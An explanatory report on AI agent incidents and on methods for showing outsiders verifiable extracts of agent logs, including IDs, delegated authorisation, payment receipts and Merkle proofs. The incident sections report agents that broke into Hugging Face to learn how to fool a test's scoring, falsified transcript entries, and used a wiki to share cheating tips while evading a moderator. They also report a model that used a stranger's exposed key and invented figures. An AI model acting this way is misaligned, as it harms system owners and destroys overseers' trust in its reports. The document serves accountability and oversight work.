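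The transcripts changed the explanation of the attack. Many news reports had described it as an attempt to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. This finding is valuable to anyone designing tests or monitoring agents, but was probably less valuable to Hugging Face, which had to replace the same credentials whatever the motive.

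Some of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified.

The investigators also checked whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the action that had written each one. From the results, they estimated that the agents in their sample had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Comparing two records in this way is a clever way for an outsider to test whether a disclosure is complete, though the test would have been stronger if the second record had come from someone other than OpenAI.

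The original plan was for two days on site, but the investigators returned twice. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, they received almost 1,200 more, some of them duplicates, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues say that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report.

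Even so, the investigators couldn't read most of the material themselves, because many transcripts were as long as a shelf of books. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The transcripts also didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.

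Critics thought the terms gave OpenAI too much control. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports several of their objections. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the review to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is gone and the investigators have days to read thousands of pages. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that groups like METR depend on AI companies for future access, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms. He wanted dozens of independent people to have as much time and access as they needed. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, told OpenAI he was concerned about the review's limited scope.

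Wildeford's comparison is fairer about the time than about the evidence. Wijk and colleagues believe they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board in the week of the attack, so most of the evidence from that week was available. They also called the exercise an excellent precedent and thanked OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming. But the chosen dates left out relevant activity. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

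OpenAI's redaction right is harder to judge. The report marks one redaction, about how the main model was trained and used, and says at the start that OpenAI made no others important to the report's conclusions. Readers therefore know much more than they would if OpenAI could secretly remove material. They still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important, and OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone before publication.

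Public authorities may eventually get further. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that 15 American states demanded that evidence about the break-in be preserved, and that California's attorney general is reportedly investigating. If the records still exist, an authority with legal powers wouldn't have to accept OpenAI's dates or list of questions.

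### Rebuilding the record of DseWiki

DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years when AI agents began filling it with posts on 24 May 2026. The agents were working on tests that OpenAI had set them, and they used the wiki to share answers and tips for cheating. A moderator noticed in June and started deleting pages. An agent then directed the others to a backup page.

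The wiki's edit history preserved what the moderator had deleted. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, used it to rebuild the pages and published them on 4 September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the group found about 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. Roughly 1,000 more were on other websites.

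The researchers could read what the agents had told each other, which is more than most outsiders see, but they could not prove who ran the agents. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can sign up as "OpenAIResearcher". About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which has many customers. The best clue was the timing. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco browsed the site as a person would, and the editing stopped the next day. This was strong circumstantial evidence that OpenAI had found out and intervened, but only OpenAI could confirm it.

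OpenAI did so on 5 September, the day after the researchers' report and a Reuters story. In its statement, the company didn't say when it had learned of the episode. According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

After the Hugging Face break-in, Casar and another Democratic congressman, Pat Ryan, had already written to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but did not confirm when.

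The outsiders got an admission but no logs. The people who ran the wiki lost control of their site for about four weeks, and OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge that its agents were responsible until 104 days after the first post. They were also unusually lucky that wiki software automatically keeps old versions of pages. If the agents had used an ordinary comment form, the moderator might have destroyed the evidence by cleaning up.

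### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI said it had stayed silent because it treated the wiki as a research matter. In the past, it had reported misalignment, its term for AI systems that fail to follow human values and safety goals, in research publications. The Hugging Face break-in had harmed the security of two companies, so OpenAI handled it as a security incident and announced it the day after making the connection. OpenAI saw the wiki as another example of behaviour it had already described. It also argued that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such cases, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes it as saying it was "past time" to define one.

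The Next Web accepts part of this. OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But a neglected wiki full of strange posts doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. Reports under the code also go to the authorities, not to the public or the people affected, so the wiki's moderator might have learned nothing even if OpenAI had reported on time.

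On 16 September the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six new cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the process:

1. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review.
2. If the case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI reports it publicly within six business days.
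3. If it needs a minor investigation, the limit is 12 business days.
4. If it needs a larger investigation, publication takes longer. This track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties.
5. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details.
6. Employees who want a case disclosed and are overruled can take it to senior leadership.

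These are promises to the public. In Fried and Sabin's account, the framework sets no deadline for telling an affected party what happened, and it gives nobody outside the company a right to request records or challenge a decision not to publish. Cases that affect outsiders are also the most likely to be put on the slowest track. Publishing a weakness before its owner has fixed it could help attackers, but that risk only justifies delaying the public report, and OpenAI could still write to the owner at once.

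One of the six cases shows why a public report isn't enough. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes an internal model that found an exposed access key on a public website, used it while looking for companies' earnings figures, and made the figures up when it still couldn't find them. The key's owner was affected but couldn't tell from a general description that the key was theirs. OpenAI may have contacted the owner privately, since it said in early September that it was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways. Washington's proposed notification duty wouldn't necessarily help, because it concerns personal information and the key might belong to a company.

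Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide framework exists, and that it hoped to inform shared standards and regulation. OpenAI says it will lean towards transparency even when it isn't sure how significant a case is. That is an improvement on how it handled the wiki. One of the six cases included incidents dating back to October 2025, which OpenAI might never have published under its old approach.

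In early September, when OpenAI had only promised a framework, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, warned that voluntary disclosure has its limits. He told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover these events, and that expanding them would be a more durable way to ensure the public learns of the next incident, whichever company causes it. Alex Bores, a member of New York's State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had answered the EU while stonewalling Congress, and whether that proved the need for mandatory rules. Jacob Steinhardt of the research organisation Transluce said AI should meet the standards applied to other high-risk scientific research.

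The wiki gives some support to Johnston's argument. If the employees who spoke to Reuters were telling the truth, the company's executives were the obstacle to disclosure, so a right to appeal to senior leadership wouldn't have helped. An outside body that could receive the complaint would be a better safeguard.

OpenAI's framework also falls short of a standard the company set for itself. Constantin quotes OpenAI's view that decisions about AI should draw on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves". A company's written summary doesn't let them do that. The transcripts given to METR and Redwood Research came much closer, but only three people could examine them, and the framework, as Fried and Sabin describe it, doesn't commit OpenAI to sharing transcripts this way again.

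### Who got an answer

The affected parties differed most in how they found out who was responsible, and nobody could ask for a log before knowing that.

| Incident | How the affected party learned who ran the agent | Delay | Who outside read the instructions or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | The email named the project | None | Anyone who looked |
| MJ Rathbun | The operator came forward but gave no name | Six days, and still incomplete | The public saw the personality file, but not the full trace |
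| Hugging Face | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents | Ten days from the first commands on its servers | Three investigators, while the public saw excerpts |
| DseWiki | OpenAI confirmed it after outsiders published evidence | 104 days from the first post | The public saw the agents' posts, but not their instructions |

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* reports that people acting alone usually have little money or support, and DseWiki fits that pattern. A moderator spent June deleting pages without getting a public explanation, while a research group and an international news agency got one within a day. Hugging Face had more resources, including its own security staff, outside forensic specialists and a chief executive whose demands made headlines.

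The other two cases fit less well. Pike needed no resources, because the record was public and a stranger searched it without being asked. Shambaugh had technical skill and a large audience, but neither could make an anonymous operator hand over a log. Access depended at least as much on how the deployer set up its agent as on who sought the records.

We can't tell from four publicised incidents how often outsiders get an answer. Suppose 1,000 people asked for an agent's records last year. If 990 of them got a prompt and honest reply, journalists would still report on a few of the other ten. If none of them did, most would have given up without telling a journalist. People who never realised that an agent had affected them wouldn't be among the 1,000 in either case.

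These cases also differ from those where access probably matters most. None of the four affected parties was trying to correct a decision about a job, a loan or a home. Pike was a recipient, and Shambaugh began as something like a counterparty. Hugging Face and DseWiki owned systems that agents had misused. The trouble was easy to notice in all four cases, whereas the rental applicant got an ordinary refusal letter from an agent that was following its instructions.

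The incidents also don't show whether change came from the records or from the publicity. AI Village changed its agents' instructions after Willison published the log and Pike's angry post spread, and either might have been enough. The possible harms of access are equally hard to judge. None of the incidents involved an impostor, competitor or abusive former partner, and none of the outsiders relied on a statutory right to see a log. Counting ordinary requests would be more informative. A regulator could ask large deployers how many people requested records of an agent's actions, how many received an extract, and how many of those then got a mistake corrected.

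## Methods for showing part of a log and proving it genuine

In three of those four incidents, outsiders first had to find out who ran the agent. A deployer willing to cooperate must then separate the entries an outsider should see from the rest of the log. Engineers have proposed ways to name an agent, record what its principal authorised, give the other party a receipt, and prove that a few entries come from a longer log. Most of these proposals are drafts or prototypes, and their designers mainly had companies in mind rather than individuals such as rental applicants.

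### Naming the agent and whoever answers for it

An agent identifier is a string of characters that refers to only one agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues) suggests that it could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives each "instance" its own ID. An instance is roughly one chat session, and two instances of the same product can behave differently because their instructions differ or because an attacker has hijacked one. The ID can contain or link to facts such as the deployer's name, safety certificates and past incidents.

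If the landlord's refusal letter had carried an ID, the applicant could have quoted it in a complaint, and the landlord's software company could have found the right session. The ID needn't reveal the same information to everyone. Chan and colleagues suggest that only government authorities might see a user's verified identity. This would protect users' safety as well as their privacy. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and the people behind them.

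An ID is only useful if it is hard to fake. An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the reader, invent one and attribute it to a respectable company, or copy a genuine one onto a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent changes in transit, and digital signatures expose invented IDs. To prevent copying, the software also has to tie the ID to the particular message. The account names on DseWiki had none of these protections.

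Agent2Agent, a current open standard that lets agents from different companies work together, has each agent's server publish an "agent card" at a standard web address. The card names the provider and lists what the agent can do. According to *We Have All the Cards* (2026), signing the card is optional, and even a genuine signed card can contain false claims. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that no third party checks the contents, so a malicious operator can publish anything. The cards are also meant for software, so a neighbour who opens a stray email from an agent would not see one.

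Businesses could refuse to deal with agents that have no ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that this is easier for a service that expects only agents than for one that also deals with ordinary software. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. That is a sensible start, but an operator like the one behind MJ Rathbun would leave the ID off unless a platform such as GitHub required it.

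### Recording what the principal authorised

An outsider may know whose agent it is without knowing what the agent is allowed to do. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cites South and colleagues' (2025) argument that agents need "authenticated delegation", which lets others verify who authorised an agent to act. The landlord's agent lacked this. It logged in to the screening website with the landlord's password, so the screening company couldn't tell the agent from the landlord.

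Many websites already use a better method, OAuth, when one app asks for permission to use another. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, explain how agents could use it. In the landlord's case, it would work like this:

1. The agent asks the screening company for access to tenant reports.
2. The company asks the landlord to log in and approve the request. The agent never sees the password.
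3. The company gives the agent a token, a digital pass that identifies both the agent and the landlord.
4. The agent shows the token each time it requests a report.

The password "maple-4471" would then never enter the log, and the screening company would have its own record that the landlord had authorised this agent.

Kasselman and colleagues also say that a tap on "approve" in the agent's own window is not sufficient authorisation. They say the agent should follow it by getting permission from the authorisation server, which could, for example, send a request to an app on the landlord's phone. An approval like entry 6 would then exist in a record the agent didn't write, though that record still wouldn't show whether the landlord had read anything in those four seconds.

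A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, has since adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft. The draft lists the minimum that an audit record must contain, including the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the action and the time. Zhao points out that the list leaves out details such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording that the landlord's agent sent two emails, but not that one went to the neighbour.

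Under another draft submitted to the IETF, the user would sign a record containing the agent's permitted scope, its time limit and a digital fingerprint of the operator's instructions before the agent starts. The signed record would go into a log that allows additions but no deletions. Scott Shambaugh could have used such a record to check whether the personality file had changed since the operator approved it.

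### Receipts for what an agent buys

Payments have some of the most detailed rules for giving the other party a record at the time of the action. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. Its specification and sample code are public, but they don't show how many shops use it.

AP2 relies on "mandates", signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. Suppose someone wants two concert tickets for at most $1,000 and lets an agent buy them overnight. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase goes roughly as follows:

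1. The user signs two "open" mandates, one with the conditions for the tickets and one with the payment limits.
2. The agent finds tickets for $840, and the seller signs the order and the price.
3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that exact order.
4. The payment companies check the payment mandate, and the seller checks the checkout mandate.
5. The agent gets a receipt for the order and another for the payment.

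AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains which mandate goes to whom:

| Party | What it receives | What it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket seller | Checkout mandate | The $1,000 budget |
| Company that supplies the card details | Payment mandate and receipt | The list of items |
| Seller's payment processor | Payment mandate | The list of items |
| User's agent | Both mandates and both receipts | Full card details |

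The seller can verify that the buyer authorised an $840 purchase without learning that the buyer would have paid $1,000. But AP2 allows one company to play several roles, and a seller that processes its own payments might see the $1,000 budget.

The receipts also protect each side from the other. UCP (2026), the documentation for a related shopping standard, requires the checkout mandate to include the seller's signature. If the seller later claims that the price was $940, the buyer has a signed order for $840. In a dispute, the parties can check that the mandates and receipts match. But the specification sets no minimum time for keeping them, so a buyer who complains a year later may find that the seller has deleted its copies.

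A similar receipt would suit the plumber. It could show that the landlord had authorised the agent to book this job at $480 for Thursday, without revealing the $600 limit. It wouldn't show whether the agent had lied while haggling. AP2 also offers nothing to people outside the sale, such as the rental applicant, who needs entries from the log itself.

### Proving one entry among a million

A tamper-evident log uses hashes, which are fixed-length fingerprints of data. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte hash however long the data is. Changing even one letter gives a completely different hash, and finding two texts with the same hash is practically impossible.

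In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks every link after it. But anyone checking an old entry has to follow the chain from there to the end. In a log of about a million entries, this could require more than 30 megabytes of hashes.

A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. For a log with eight entries, the software does the following:

1. It hashes each of the eight entries.
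2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four.
3. It repeats this to get two hashes, and then one, the "root".

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the landlord gives the applicant the entry and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. The applicant hashes entry 3, combines the result with the hash for entry 4, combines that with the hash for entries 1 and 2, and combines that with the hash for entries 5 to 8. If the last result matches the root, entry 3 was in the log in exactly that form.

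Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes, about as much data as a short paragraph of text. The reader sees none of the other 1,048,575 entries.

In the landlord's log, however, the proof for entry 3 includes the hash for entry 4, which is the rival's screening report. An applicant who knew the rival's name and the entry's format could guess the rest. Trying every monthly income up to $20,000 in steps of $100, with and without an eviction filing, takes about 400 guesses, which a laptop could hash almost instantly. A match would reveal the rival's income. To prevent this, the software should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and disclose that number only with the entry. AP2 guards against a similar attack by requiring a type of signature that differs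 each time, so a payment company can't identify an order by hashing likely ones.

The landlord may also need to show only part of an entry. Entry 1, for example, contains both the applicant's income requirement and the plumber's price limit. If the software hashes each sentence separately, it can reveal one sentence and give only hashes for the others. The credential format that UCP specifies for its mandates supports such selective disclosure. The software has to separate the sentences when it writes the log, because splitting an entry after a complaint would change its hash.

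A proof is only as trustworthy as its root, because a landlord who calculates the root after receiving a complaint can edit the log first. The agent could instead print the 64-character root at the foot of the refusal letter. From 09:26 the applicant would hold a fingerprint of entries 1 to 7, so any later change to them would be detectable. For people who never get a letter, a public timestamping service could store the root.

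### What *Right to History* built

Zhang (2026) built PunkGo, a log of this kind for agents that run on people's own computers. In *Right to History*, Zhang argues that individuals are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of every action an agent takes on their hardware. This right belongs to the agent's owner, so it would help the landlord rather than the applicant. But the owner can pass the proofs to anyone, and software that doesn't come from PunkGo can check them.

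Zhang measured PunkGo on a desktop computer:

| Measurement or test | Result |
|---|---|
| Typical time to record an action | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds |
| Actions recorded per second | About 400 |
| Proof for one of 10,000 entries | 14 hashes, or 448 bytes |
| Time to produce that proof | About 19 milliseconds |
| One of five entries altered behind the software's back | Proof failed, as it should |
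| Ten proofs checked with separate software | All ten passed |

The landlord's agent took eleven steps in an hour and a half, so the extra work would hardly slow it down. Very long logs are harder for PunkGo to handle because it loads every stored hash each time it builds a proof, and Zhang found a test with 100,000 entries impractical. A proof for a million entries would still be only 640 bytes, but PunkGo would need more efficient code to produce it.

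PunkGo can stop an agent from altering its own history, but a landlord with full control of the laptop could still edit the log and rebuild the whole tree. A root printed in the refusal letter would expose the change. PunkGo also doesn't record actions it blocks for exceeding the agent's permissions, although Zhang says it could, so a blocked first attempt would not appear in the log.

A permanent log can also conflict with a person's right to have their data deleted. If the rival applicant asked for deletion, removing entry 4 would break the tree. Zhang suggests encrypting each person's entries with a separate key and destroying that key on request. Nobody could then read the rival's report, but the proof for entry 3 would still work. PunkGo doesn't have this feature yet.

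### Why a valid log may still mislead

A signature shows that nobody has changed an entry since someone signed it. It doesn't show that the agent logged everything it did, or that the entry was true when the agent wrote it.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. The agent's log for March has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain, and it lists three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which handles all outgoing email, lists four. Someone reading only the agent's log would not notice the discrepancy. The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account.

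Zhao then proves more generally that if the agent and the people running it write all the records, no method of reading them can establish that every action followed the rules. The records can look the same whether or not they left out a violation. A single violation is much easier to prove. If the gateway delivered an email and a complete, independent record of approvals contains none for that email, the firm's claim is false. An extract can likewise help an applicant prove that a landlord broke a rule, but not that the landlord always follows it.

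In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 software frameworks for running agents and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the framework. They then made one coding agent's software falsify its own log in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The log's hash chain passed as valid every time, but a separate ledger of the messages to and from the model revealed all 28 falsifications.

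In a stricter test, Dai and colleagues fixed their checking rules before the runs began. Comparing logs with the ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. Without a ledger, panels of three readers spotted 37% of the altered logs in another set and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered ones. Logs can also be unintentionally incomplete. SWE-agent, a widely used program, left tool calls out of its logs in 19 of 28 ordinary runs.

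This is strong evidence for keeping a second record, although the tests covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes and mostly assumed that whoever ran the ledger was honest. The model provider can guard against a dishonest operator by keeping its own copies of the model calls. In the stricter test, the provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly. Under zero data retention, though, the provider may have no copies to compare. A ledger also reduces privacy, since the landlord's ledger would hold another copy of the rival's income and the $600 limit.

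The landlord may not need a full ledger, because the email provider and the screening company already hold some of the evidence. Neither can confirm the reasoning in entry 5, though. The applicant would also need the court file to show that the eviction filing belongs to someone else, because the log and the screening company's records contain the same mistake.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes linking the records of the user, the agent and each outside service. Each would keep its own records under a shared reference number, so that an auditor could compare them. If a traveller asked for a cheap flight and got a business-class ticket they couldn't cancel, the linked records could show whether the traveller's agent, the booking agency's agent or the airline's agent made the mistake.

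The shared number would also make it easier to track a person's activity across companies, so Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using different numbers for different services. Even a public log that contains only hashes reveals when something happened. Kühlewind and Birkholz's design can't help if an outside service refuses to keep records or if everyone colludes. It is also at an early stage, and the IETF declined a request for a session on agent auditing in July 2026, according to *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026).

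### Letting a trusted intermediary read the log

Some complaints, such as the plumber's about the false "most", depend on an entry the outsider can't safely see. An ombudsman or auditor could read the entry and report only the answer. Kühlewind and Birkholz say systems should be able to encrypt sensitive parts of a record so only a specific auditor can read them.

The intermediary would have to restrict the questions. If the plumber could ask whether the limit was above $500, then whether it was above $550, and keep going, ten yes-or-no answers would be enough to find the exact figure among 1,024 possible whole-dollar amounts. It is safer for the intermediary to answer only whether something the agent actually said was true.

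An intermediary could also check what the landlord removed from an extract. A landlord might remove an embarrassing entry by labeling it "another person's data", and the applicant couldn't tell. The results for Dai's human readers suggest that careful reading alone wouldn't be enough to detect a false log, so the intermediary should also be able to get records from the email provider and the screening company.

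It is harder to decide who should pay for the intermediary and who should choose it. If the plumber had to pay, a review could easily cost more than the $120 he might have gained. If the landlord paid and chose, reviewers would have a reason to please landlords to get more work. Control over the terms matters even when no one pays a fee, as when OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigators could examine.

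Deployers should probably pay for reviews, and neither side should choose the reviewer. A regulator could approve a list of reviewers and assign them in turn. If a simple review cost $90, 1,000 landlords paying $9 a year each could fund 100 reviews a year. The software company could collect the money with its subscription, so that a landlord with one flat wouldn't face a large bill after a single complaint. The outsider could pay a small deposit, refunded unless the complaint was frivolous, to discourage people from using reviews to harass someone.

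Reviews of this kind would suit small disputes over a few entries, but investigating discrimination would still take a regulator.

### Three extracts from the landlord's log

The following extracts assume that the log hashes each sentence separately with its own random number, and that someone other than the landlord holds the root. Every extract lists all the entries by number and gives a reason for each gap, so the landlord can't drop an entry unnoticed. The applicant, the plumber and the neighbour could compare their extracts and still not find the password, the $600 limit or the rival's exact income.

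The applicant should get this extract as soon as possible, and ideally before the rival signs the lease:

| Entry | What the applicant receives | What the landlord removes, and why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Instructions | The rent and the rules on income and evictions | The repair instructions and price limit, because they concern the plumber |
| 2. Login | The time and the name of the screening company | The password, because it could open other people's reports |
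| 3. Applicant's report | All of it | Nothing |
| 4. Rival's report | A note that the entry concerns someone else | The contents, to protect the rival |
| 5. Reasoning | "The filing rules out the first." | The other sentences, because they are partly or wholly about the rival |
| 6. Approval | All of it, including the four seconds | Nothing |
| 7. Misdirected letter | The text, the time and the fact that it went to the wrong person | The neighbour's name and address, to protect the neighbour |
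| 8. Refusal letter | All of it | Nothing |
| 9 to 11. Repair | A note that these entries concern a repair | The contents, because they have no bearing on the refusal |

The applicant can't dispute the eviction filing in entry 3 without seeing it. Showing them the whole entry reveals a stranger's filing, but nobody knows yet that it is a stranger's.

The landlord might prefer to withhold the four seconds recorded in entry 6, but disclosing them would not expose any other outsider's data. A large company could reasonably remove the name of the employee who tapped "approve".

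The removals in entry 5 protect the new tenant less than they seem to, because the income rule in entry 1 still reveals the lowest income the tenant could have. Revealing that minimum seems acceptable because it lets the applicant check an excuse about income, but revealing the tenant's actual income of $6,900 wouldn't be.

The plumber should get his extract only after both sides have agreed on the price:

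| Entry | What the plumber receives | What the landlord removes, and why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Instructions | "Get the leak fixed." | The price limit, because it would help him in future negotiations, and the letting rules, because they don't concern him |
| 2 to 8. Letting | A note that these entries concern a letting | The contents, to protect the applicants, the neighbour and the landlord's password |
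| 9. Reasoning | A note that an intermediary can check the agent's statement | The contents, because they include the price limit |
| 10. Message | All of it | Nothing |
| 11. Outcome | The price of $480 and the booking for Thursday | Nothing |

The plumber already has the message in entry 10, but the log's copy is useful because the landlord can't later deny that the agent sent it. Blacking out only the number in entry 9 wouldn't be enough, because the rest of the entry would suggest that the landlord could pay more than $420, and the plumber could use that when quoting for the next job.

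The neighbour needs only a receipt, and the landlord should send it as soon as anyone notices the mistake:

| Entry | What the neighbour receives | What the landlord removes, and why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6. Letting | A note that these entries concern other people | The contents, to protect the applicants and the landlord's password |
| 7. Misdirected letter | The time, the address the agent used, the landlord's contact details and a reference number | Another copy of the letter, because it contains the applicant's name and the refusal |
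| 8. Refusal letter | A note that the entry concerns someone else | The contents, for the same reason |
| 9 to 11. Repair | A note that these entries concern a repair | The contents, because they don't concern the neighbour |

The receipt should also include a request that the neighbour delete the letter. The neighbour will probably want to know how the agent got their address, but entry 7 doesn't record that. The landlord would have to search the agent's contacts and earlier emails to find out. A better log would have recorded where the address came from when the agent first used it.
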